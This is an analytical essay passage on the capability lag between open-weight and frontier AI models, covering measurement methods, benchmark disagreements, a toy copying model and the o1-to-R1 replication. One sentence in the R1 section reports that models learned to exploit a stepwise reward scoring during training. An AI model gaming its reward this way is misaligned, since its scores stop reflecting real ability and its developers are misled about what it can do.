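The seven-month figure for China covers nearly the same period as the three-month one, and most leading Chinese models are open. But the three-month figure also includes American open models. In the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model on the ECI, so for a few weeks there was no lag. According to Epoch AI, no Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release. The China comparison also uses a stricter rule, which treats two models as level only if their scores are within 1 point.

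### The lag at release and afterwards

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag much as Lambert does, counting back from the day an open model's weights became public. It uses scores from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which is meant for comparing models over several years.

| Open model | Weights published | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
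| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

These major releases were therefore roughly two to six months behind when they came out. But by 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, although neither it nor the closed model it had matched (Claude Fable 5.1) had changed. An open model's score stays the same after release, so its lag grows by a day each day until a better open model replaces it.

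Kimi K3's lag grew from 95 days in late July to 194 on 3 November. If it was still the best open model that day, the lag for open models as a group fell overnight to 64 days. If each new open leader arrives three months behind and is replaced three months later, the lag ranges from three to six months and averages four and a half. Lags measured on release days are therefore lower than lags averaged over every day, even if the method is otherwise the same.

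The lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days before it published the weights. Measured to the start of sales, the lag is 52 days, which is the better figure for Moonshot's ability as a competitor. The ratchet objection concerns what people can download, so the better figure there is the 64 days to the publication of the weights.

The capability gap also fluctuates. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that for about three months after Kimi K3, Chinese developers released only smaller, cheaper models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released new flagships. Artificial Analysis then expected the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights to cut the gap on its main index from 12 points to 3. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives the scores as 55 for Kimi and 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5.

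Six weeks later the gap was back to 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Newer closed models such as Claude Fable 5.2 explain some of the increase. But Kimi's score on the index had also dropped, from 55 in October to 46 in November, probably because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in the index, so the October and December gaps are not directly comparable.

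### Timing each threshold separately

The lag can also be measured on individual benchmarks, without a combined index. An analyst sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model crossing it. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed them on 20 January 2025, a lag of 130 days (4.3 months), which matches Raschka's finding.

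Across 17 benchmarks in the spring of 2026, this method gave a lag of four to six months on public tests, whose questions anyone can see, and eight to ten months on private ones. The two sets had no benchmarks in common. On both, the lag had been shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and had grown since.

The method depends on judgement, because few benchmarks include every important model. If a missing model would probably have crossed a threshold first, the analyst has to throw that result out. It also leaves out clocks that are still running. Like every estimate here, it looks backwards, at how long open models took to reach levels they have already reached. How long they will take to reach today's frontier is a different question. (See *What a constant lag implies when the frontier speeds up or slows*.)

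### One model, six answers

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and enough organisations tested it to show how much the method matters. Z.ai placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used the Artificial Analysis index and found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4. The American and British government institutes ran their own tests, reported in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

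| Who measured | What they measured | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months at most |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall capability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| UK AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

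Part of the disagreement arises because the public can see only some of the tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model must rewrite a program in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Both tests measure software engineering, but the gap is about six times as large on the private one.

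CAISI (2026) found the same pattern in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model from April. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as good as closed models released two months earlier. CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. In three high-school mathematics competitions, it came within 3 percentage points of GPT-5.5. It trailed GPT-5.5 by much more on PortBench (44% to 78%) and on abstract puzzles that few outsiders had seen (46% to 79%).

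CAISI combines its results with a simpler version of the ECI's method, in which tasks differ in difficulty but all have the same slope. Each 400-point increase in a model's score multiplies its odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so on a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to lead, and outsiders can't check a private test. But CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick them because DeepSeek did badly on them. The eight-month figure also agrees with the threshold method's results on private tests.

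### Errors in both directions

The private tests suggest that open developers fit their models to public benchmarks more closely than closed developers do, and Epoch AI says there is some evidence for this. Developers can do it by training on similar questions or by keeping whichever version of a model scores best. If open developers do it more, the ECI gap understates the lag. Even private benchmarks consist of tasks that a computer can easily mark, so the lag in ordinary work could be longer still.

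Unreleased models also make the published lags too short. If a leader has a new model working two months before selling it, a lag measured from the release date is two months too short. Some models, such as Claude Mythos Preview, never go on general sale. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking. A comparison limited to models on general sale would miss that jump.

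Other errors make open models look worse than they are. Testers with private questions often avoid sending them to a Chinese developer and instead rent the open model from another company, whose software may run it badly. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and it reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check the set-up. The model's mathematics scores also depended on the prompt, and were 5–10% lower without one that Z.ai recommends. UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open models because it didn't look for the settings that suited them best.

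Missing data can also make open models seem further behind than they are. In October 2025, several promising open models had too few benchmark results for an ECI score, so open models as a group looked weaker than they probably were. Luck also favours closed models, because the first model to cross a threshold has often scored above its true ability, and most benchmarks include more closed models, which gives them more chances at a lucky score.

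The errors that make open models look closer to the frontier are probably larger than those that make them look further behind. Private tests show about twice the lag that public tests do, while the known problems with hosting and prompts lower open models' scores by a few percentage points. For general ability in 2026, six to eight months is therefore a better estimate of the lag than three or four. Kimi K3.1 Pro fits this estimate despite its 64-day figure, because its ECI score put it about six months behind when it went on sale in October.

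### Differences between skills and over time

The lag varies even among hacking tasks. According to Z.ai's figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at detecting software flaws, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%. But in a six-hour test of turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

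Open models seem to trail furthest on tasks that require many steps in a row. On UK AISI's short tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model released five months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in hacking. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. The results also don't show whether a model got stuck because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

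It is unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. UK AISI found that the lag in hacking shrank from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months by June 2026. Epoch AI put it at 6–7 months in October but used different tests, so this doesn't show that the lag grew again. The threshold method, which covers many skills, shows the lag growing since January 2025.

Analysts also disagree about whether Kimi K3 was a breakthrough. 佘 writes that it cut the lag from more than a year to about four months. But before Kimi K3 appeared, Epoch AI's figure for the average lag was already only three or four months, and its figure for Chinese models alone was seven months. Mowshowitz notes in *On Kimi K3* that a preliminary, unofficial ECI score put the model exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

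The rough size of the lag has been much steadier than these arguments suggest. GPT-4 kept its lead over Chinese models for 14 months, until May 2024. Since then, the average lag has been under a year by every method, on both private and public tests, while the leading developers released several generations of models. UK AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

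## What a constant lag implies when the frontier speeds up or slows

If open models always trail the frontier by the same number of months, their capability depends only on how far the leaders had got by then:

O(t) = F(t − L)

If open models trail the frontier by a constant L months, then O(t) = F(t − L), where F(t) is the capability of the frontier at time t and O(t) is the capability of open models. In that case, any extra progress the leaders make reaches the public in full L months later, so racing raises the capability that open models reach.

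If the lag stays constant, a faster frontier widens the capability gap in points, but defenders get no extra months before open models catch up.

The equation assumes that the lag stays the same whatever the leaders do. But analysts have mostly measured the lag while the leaders were advancing quickly. If the leaders slowed down, the effect on the lag would depend on why followers are behind.

### Copying and home-grown progress

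A simple model can separate two sources of followers' progress. It is an invented illustration, and nobody has measured its constants. Suppose the best open model improves at this rate, in points a month:

dO/dt = h + k(F − O)

The first term, h, is the progress followers make on their own. The second term is the progress they make by copying, including replication, and it is proportional to the gap because followers who are further behind have more to copy. The copying rate, k, is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. If k is 0.1 and the gap is 8 points, copying adds 0.8 points a month.

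If the frontier rises by g points a month, the gap changes by g − h − k(F − O). It stops changing when that expression equals zero, which gives

gap = (g − h)/k

lag = gap/g = (1 − h/g)/k

In this model, if followers can make no progress of their own (h = 0), the lag settles at the same value, 1/k, however fast the leaders go. If they can make some, the lag eventually shrinks when the leaders slow down and grows when they speed up.

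Epoch AI's May figures, a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points, imply that the frontier's rate of improvement, g, is 2 points a month. Two very different cases fit these figures equally well.

| | Home-grown progress (h) | Copying rate (k) | Share of followers' progress from copying | Gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.5 points a month | 0.1875 | 75% | 8 points | 4 months |
| Case B | 1.5 points a month | 0.0625 | 25% | 8 points | 4 months |

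The real frontier has probably risen more slowly than 2 points a month, and the real lag is probably six to eight months. If g, h and k are all 40% lower, the gap is still 8 points but the lag is 6.7 months. The results below are then the same, but everything takes two-thirds longer.

### If the leaders slow down

In this example, the frontier starts at 0, so open models start at −8, and the leaders slow from 2 points a month to 1.

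| | Leaders after slowing | Open models, case A | Open models, case B | Open models if leaders race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| After 6 months | 6 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4 |
| After 12 months | 12 | 8.8 | 12.5 | 16 |

In case A, the leaders are still 3.2 months ahead after a year, and their lead never falls below 2.7 months. In case B, the followers overtake them after about 11 months. The followers then have nothing left to copy, so the calculation no longer includes the copying term, and they continue at 1.5 points a month.

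Both sides can therefore be right, because they are talking about different quantities. Critics of racing are right that slowing down leaves the public with weaker models, by 7.2 points in case A and 3.5 in case B. In case B, supporters of keeping the lead are also right that the leaders would lose their position if they slowed this much.

The slowest speed at which leaders can keep a lead indefinitely is just above h. In case B they could slow to 1.6 points a month and stay one month ahead, whereas in case A they could go below 1. So the value of h tells a cautious company how far it can slow down, and the present lag doesn't reveal it. (See *Whether open models would have got this far without the leaders*.)

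If the leaders stopped completely, followers would catch up after 7.4 months in case A and 4.6 months in case B. With a constant lag, they would take exactly four months, because they would repeat the leaders' last four months of progress at the original speed. They take longer in the model because they slow down as they get closer and have less left to copy.

### If the leaders speed up

A faster frontier also offers a way to tell the two cases apart, because they predict different lags. If g doubles to 4 points a month, the lag settles at 4.7 months in case A and 10 months in case B, but only after a long time.

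| Time since the frontier's speed doubled | Lag in case A | Lag in case B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 4.0 months | 4.0 months |
| 3 months | 3.3 months | 3.7 months |
| 6 months | 3.8 months | 4.5 months |
| 12 months | 4.4 months | 6.2 months |
| 24 months | 4.6 months | 8.2 months |
| Eventually | 4.7 months | 10.0 months |

The lag shrinks at first in both cases. The wider gap immediately gives followers more to copy, and they are still reaching levels that the leaders passed at the old, slower speed. After six months the cases differ by only three weeks, far less than existing measures of the lag differ from each other. Someone who checked too early could easily conclude that the lag was constant.

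The frontier has already sped up once. Epoch AI estimates that it rose by 6 points a year until OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, and has risen by 14 points a year since. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. In a separate report, Epoch AI found no such change on WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, possibly because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions.

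The table uses Epoch AI's scores to measure the lag every six months across this change. The last column gives the time since a closed model first scored higher than the best open one.

| Date | Best open model | Best closed model | Gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of February 2024 | Mixtral 8x7B (118.0) | Claude 3 Opus (126.5) | 8.5 points | 11.6 months |
| End of August 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B (129.0) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) | 1.0 points | 2.4 months |
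| End of February 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (139.7) | o1 (142.7) | 3.0 points | 2.4 months |
| End of August 2025 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking (144.8) | GPT-5 (150.0) | 5.2 points | 4.5 months |
| End of February 2026 | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2) | 8.0 points | 6.7 months |
| End of August 2026 | Kimi K3 (157.3) | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | 5.2 points | 5.9 months |

The lag has grown from 2.4 months to about six since the frontier sped up, which looks more like case B. But the lag was not constant before then. The frontier had barely advanced in the year after GPT-4, and open models were still catching up when the leaders sped up, so nobody knows what the lag would have become at the old pace.

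The followers also changed. The best open model came first from Mistral in France, then from Meta, and then from Chinese developers, whose own progress and rate of copying may be quite different. A single release can also change the result substantially, as Kimi K3 did in July 2026 when it cut the gap from more than 10 points to about 5.

### The acceleration of 2026

A second speed-up may now be under way. The evidence comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published figures for the company's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki acknowledged that competitors would see more clearly where OpenAI stands, but thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more.

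OpenAI reports the loss as log-perplexity, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the fragment of text that came next, averaged over all fragments. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and the model that began to produce major mathematical results about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next fragment rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

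*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the testing organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the loss figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased internal model.

If g in the invented model rose sevenfold, the lag would eventually reach 5.1 months in case A and 14.3 months in case B. But g is measured in ECI points, and the ECI frontier has not sped up nearly that much. It rose from 156.2 in early February to 162.5 in early June, or about 1.5 points a month, and no model in Epoch AI's data had scored higher by the end of August.

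The two scales can differ this much because pretraining loss misses a large part of progress. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), loss also changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the ECI frontier rose by nearly 30 points in that time.

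In open models, too, about half of the progress did not come from better prediction. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the loss of 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal loss, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall.

OpenAI's faster pace may not last. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. That would make loss fall steeply without permanently speeding up the frontier. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement error. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text and may not have corrected for a change in how the models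 split text into fragments.

METR plotted Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, on the company's own version of the capability index and found a recent trend of 29 points a year. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) finds that a single jump with Claude Mythos, followed by growth about 1.6 times as fast as before, also fits the data quite well. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's disagree about recent progress, perhaps because Anthropic's gives more weight to coding and Epoch AI's to mathematics.

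Speed-ups at individual companies also don't add up to an equal speed-up of the frontier. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of notes begun in 2024, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, but the frontier's did not double twice. When Anthropic sped up, it first had to catch up with OpenAI. A follower that learns from every leader would have gained less from Anthropic's speed-up than Anthropic's own rate of progress suggests.

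### Why the lag has not settled the question

Even if the frontier sped up in February, the followers have had too little time to adjust. Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale about eight months later and was about six months behind on the ECI. In the invented model, eight months after the frontier's speed doubles, the lag is 4.1 months in case A and 5.1 months in case B. That one-month difference is too small to detect when reasonable methods disagree by several months.

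The followers may also have sped up for their own reasons, for example by using AI to write their code. In case B, if h doubles along with g, the lag shrinks at first and then returns to four months, instead of growing to ten. In the long run, followers who mostly make their own progress would then look almost the same as followers who mostly copy.

Some evidence suggests that followers have beaten their earlier trend. In July, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, based on when American models had reached the same level. It also forecast that Moonshot would match Claude Mythos Preview's estimated ECI of 161 in late December, 8.6 months after Anthropic announced that model. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached 162 when it went on sale in October, six and a half months after the Mythos announcement. That was earlier than the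 forecast's 90% range allowed, though the comparison is rough because the margin of error on the Mythos estimate runs from 158 to 166.

That could mean more home-grown progress, more copying or both. The same essay found that Chinese developers had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since the autumn of 2025. It suggested distillation, the relative ease of catching up, training aimed at well-known tests, and luck as possible reasons. Only separate evidence on copying could show how much each contributed. (See *How much distillation carries from leaders to followers*.)

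Unreleased models create an error in the other direction. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since 24 February, six weeks before it was announced. If leaders keep their best models private for longer as they speed up, the published lag can stay constant while the true lag grows. Followers also can't distil a model until they have access to it, so the copying term should depend on what the leaders have released or revealed as well as the true frontier.

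A better test would measure leaders' and followers' models on the same scale, date them by when training finished, and continue for at least a year after the frontier clearly speeds up or slows down. Anyone can already measure an open model's loss, as Ivanov did, but OpenAI measured its own models on text from its private code. To make the results comparable, OpenAI would have to run open models on that text too, or publish its models' results on a shared set.

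### A higher level or an earlier one

Critics who say that racing raises the capability of open models could mean that people get a capability they would otherwise never have had, or that they get it sooner. If AI keeps advancing with or without a race, "sooner" is more accurate. Open models are more capable on any given date because they reached each level earlier.

In the example of leaders who halve their speed, racing makes open models 7.2 points better after a year in case A and 3.5 points better in case B. The same effect, measured in time, looks like this:

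| | When open models reach 16 points | How much sooner racing gets them there |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders race | Month 12 | |
| Leaders slow down, case A | Month 18.8 | 6.8 months |
| Leaders slow down, case B | Month 14.4 | 2.4 months |

For someone worried about a particular danger, such as help with making a virus, the figures in months are more useful because they can be compared directly with the time needed to build defences. A difference of 7 points can't be used this way until someone knows which abilities lie within those points.

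Time gained by slowing down can be lost later. If leaders spend a year at half speed and then return to their old speed, they stay six months behind where they would have been, but they might instead go faster than before. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that if companies stop training better models but keep finding better methods, they build up an overhang of unused progress. When the limit on training ends, they can use it all at once and may return close to the original trend. Rivals could also steal the unused methods before then.

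Larsen and colleagues still support a limit. They argue that an overhang makes things worse overall only if the harm from faster progress later outweighs the value of the extra time, and that rapid catch-up might never come, because the limit could last or end gradually. This matters for the ratchet objection because a short slowdown followed by rapid catch-up might delay open models by only a few weeks.

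Racing can permanently raise the capability of open models if development later stops. Suppose every country agreed to halt development at month 12 of the example. Open models would stay at 16 points if the leaders had raced, but at 8.8 or 12.5 if they had slowed down. An agreement could not lower that level, because nobody can recall published weights. People who expect a lasting halt therefore have a stronger reason to object to racing beforehand than people who expect AI to keep advancing whatever anyone does.

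## Whether open models would have got this far without the leaders

The ratchet objection is based on the assumption that followers would reach each new level later, or not at all, without the leaders' example. Reasoning models are a good place to start testing this, because a leader announced the first one and a follower later explained in detail how it made its own.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

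OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. According to its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the model to work through problems in a long chain of thought. The model's accuracy kept rising with more training and with more time to think. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the best mathematics students in American high schools, o1 solved 74% of the problems and the older GPT-4o solved 12%.

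OpenAI published several examples of the model's reasoning, but it didn't say how it had scored answers during training or how much compute it had used. It showed users only summaries of the reasoning and cited competitive advantage as one reason.

DeepSeek released R1 130 days after the announcement and published its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The researchers started from the company's own base model and gave it problems with answers that a program could check. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem, and the program rewarded those that had the right answer in the required format. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9% without any human-written examples of reasoning. DeepSeek then added more training, partly to make the reasoning readable, and the finished R1 scored 79.8%.

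The researchers had to find out for themselves which parts of this mattered. Their first base models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, didn't improve. They tried rewarding each step of the reasoning separately, but steps were hard to define and models learned to exploit the scoring. They also tried tree search, which works well for board games, but a text can continue in far too many ways. They could not have avoided any of these failures by reading OpenAI's announcement.

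Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ computing operations to train and o1 about ten times as many. The o1 figure is a guess based on the assumptions that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, which SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* also reports, and that the reinforcement learning took relatively little compute. DeepSeek's figure of $294,000 for R1 covers the reinforcement learning and some of the data, but not the much more expensive base model.

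There is some evidence that DeepSeek could have done this without o1. Its researchers published their reinforcement learning algorithm in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. They also tested the method on a small mathematics model that Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before o1, so that the model couldn't have learned from o1's reasoning. The version DeepSeek trained scored 18.1% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 4.6% for Alibaba's ordinary version.

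But that test shows only that the method works without o1's outputs. DeepSeek might still have tried it on a large scale because of o1. Its main base model was not free of OpenAI's influence either. DeepSeek says it didn't deliberately add such material, but the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. (See *How much distillation carries from leaders to followers*.)

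Several developers released reasoning models within months of o1. One explanation is that the announcement of o1 prompted them to build their own. Another is that base models had recently become good enough for reinforcement learning to succeed, so many developers were about to discover the same thing. Beren Millidge makes this point about base models in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and DeepSeek's failures with small models support it. Both explanations are probably partly right.

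### Why it helps to know that something works

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new approach can work at all. If it can, each experiment has a 10% chance of finding a version that works. Each failed experiment makes the developer more doubtful, unless a rival has already shown that the approach works.

| Failed experiments so far | Developer's belief that the approach can work | Chance that the next experiment succeeds | The same chance if a rival has shown it works |
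|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2% | 10% |
| 10 | 8% | 0.8% | 10% |
| 20 | 3% | 0.3% | 10% |

A developer who knows that the rival succeeded is therefore right to keep going after many failures. Even an approach that works has a 12% chance of failing twenty times in a row.

Developers gain much less from the announcement if they already expected the approach to work. A developer who was 80% confident at the start would still give the next experiment a 5.8% chance of success after ten failures. DeepSeek had been using reinforcement learning for mathematics before o1, so it probably gained less from the news than a developer who had never tried it.

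In November 2024, two months before R1, the writer Gwern took an extreme view for the sake of argument in *The State of Chinese AI*: Chinese developers mostly chased Western results because these were "derisked". They would catch up with any given result, but the frontier would have moved on by then. R1 fits this view quite well, except that DeepSeek also published a working recipe that OpenAI had kept to itself.

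An older example comes from biology. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Within about seven months, a small academic team built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, using roughly half as much compute by Epoch AI's estimate. It scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy on which AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. The team knew that the problem could be solved and knew the broad design of AlphaFold 2, but not its exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. DeepMind published those details on 15 July 2021, the same day that RoseTTAFold's paper came out.

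Replication can be faster still. Epoch AI passes on a rumour that Anthropic replicated a reasoning model within about two weeks of the o1 announcement. If the rumour is true, Anthropic must have been nearly ready, and the announcement can't have brought its model forward by much.

### What followers have invented

Followers have also produced methods of their own. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), is a cheaper alternative to an older one called PPO. PPO usually needs a second model, about as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will turn out. GRPO does without it by comparing each answer with others to the same question:

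advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

If 4 of 16 answers are right and earn 1 point each, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) makes models cheaper to run by compressing the intermediate results that a model stores for all the earlier text as it writes. Without compression, these results can fill much of a chip's memory. Moonshot worked on the optimiser, the procedure that sets how much each weight changes during training. Its MuonClip modifies Muon, an optimiser from outside the company, to help keep large training runs stable.

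Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish little about how they train their best models, so it is hard to say which leaders have adopted these methods. Millidge wrote in 2025 that Muon was beginning to replace the standard optimiser, but did not name any leader that had switched.

These inventions show that followers make progress of their own. But most of the inventions save compute, which helps a follower reach a known level with fewer chips. They are weaker evidence that followers would have found the way to a new level by themselves.

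Followers also build on each other's work and, possibly, on data that leaders paid for. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* relays unverified accounts from people in the Chinese industry that many developers wait for DeepSeek's next open base model and then improve it with expert-labelled examples. By these accounts, a leader might pay about $10 million for a set of examples that nobody else can buy for a month or two, after which followers can buy part of it for $1–2 million.

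If that is common, some of the followers' lag is the time it takes for the data to go on sale, and without the leaders they would have to pay the full price. But this can't be the full explanation. According to AI Proem, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on about 15 trillion fragments of text and images, starting from its own earlier base model. Kimi and GLM models have also scored higher than DeepSeek's.

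### How falling costs bring each level within reach

Even a follower that copied nothing would find each level getting cheaper. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test, and in 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the relationship between spending and performance as

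performance = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money spent on training compute. The function f_h converts money into computing operations, and improves as chips get cheaper for the work they do. The function f_a converts operations into performance, and improves as developers find better algorithms.

This progress has two effects. The access effect is that reaching a given level of capability costs less, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model. This applies to the leaders too, so they can stay ahead while everyone else reaches the leaders' earlier levels. Pilz and colleagues adapted the distinction from Tucker and colleagues' *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied it to the amount of training data.

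The access effect matters for the ratchet objection because it would eventually put a dangerous capability within a follower's reach even if the leaders revealed nothing more. How soon depends on how fast hardware and software improve. Pilz and colleagues cite research showing that the computing power AI chips deliver per dollar doubles about every two years. Software is improving faster, but estimates of its rate vary widely. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold.

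Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using methods and text collections that researchers had published between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. Together they gave an improvement of 1.57 times a year. That figure leaves out reinforcement learning and everything companies keep secret, so it is a rough lower estimate of what a follower could gain from published work.

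These rates give a rough idea of how long a follower would take on its own. Suppose a leader spends ten times as much on training as a follower whose budget stays constant. If software improves by a factor of s each year and chips by a factor of 1.41, the follower can afford the leader's present level after log(10) / log(1.41s) years.

| Yearly improvement in software | Time to reach the leader's present level |
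|---|---|
| 1.57 times (published work, small models) | 35 months |
| 2 times (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 27 months |
| 10 times (Epoch AI's best guess) | 10 months |
| 50 times (high end of the range) | 6 months |

If the follower's budget doubled every year, the first figure would fall to 19 months and the third to 8.

But the leaders probably contributed to the faster rates. Epoch AI attributes much of the progress to better data, including text that stronger models wrote. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the fall in the cost of running models to distillation. Without a frontier model to learn from, followers' software might therefore improve more slowly than Epoch AI's best guess.

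### Whether followers get the full benefit of better algorithms

Pilz and colleagues assume in their basic model that every developer benefits equally from progress. They acknowledge that this is too simple, because leaders increasingly keep their advances secret. Those advances then spread mainly when other developers discover them independently, when someone leaks them, or when employees change jobs.

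Some algorithms may also help large developers more. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained small language models with and without various inventions. Most saved little compute, and about the same proportion at every model size. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved a larger proportion as models got better. It needed about an eighth as much compute as the older LSTM design to reach an easy target, and about a twenty-ninth as much to reach a harder one.

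Gundlach and colleagues estimate, by extrapolating to 2023 budgets, that algorithms had become 3,360 times as efficient since 2012. For very small training runs, the improvement might be only about twentyfold. If so, developers with small budgets gain far less from new algorithms than the headline figures suggest.

The extrapolation is long, since the large budgets are more than ten thousand times the size of those in the experiments. Epoch AI finds the idea plausible but doesn't want to rely too heavily on one paper. The data in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* were too sparse to show whether progress depended on scale.

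The result also matters less for DeepSeek or Moonshot than for a university. Epoch AI's estimate for R1 is about 300 times the 2023 budget that Gundlach and colleagues used, so DeepSeek was already large enough to benefit from the transformer. But the next important invention might work only at a scale that followers can't reach, and they might not recognise it because it could look unimpressive in small experiments.

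*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found algorithms that favour large training runs because they expected to do large runs. Developers who are permanently short of compute might look for and find algorithms that suit smaller ones. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that secrecy could slow low-budget developers considerably, but that they would still catch up eventually as long as some progress is shared.

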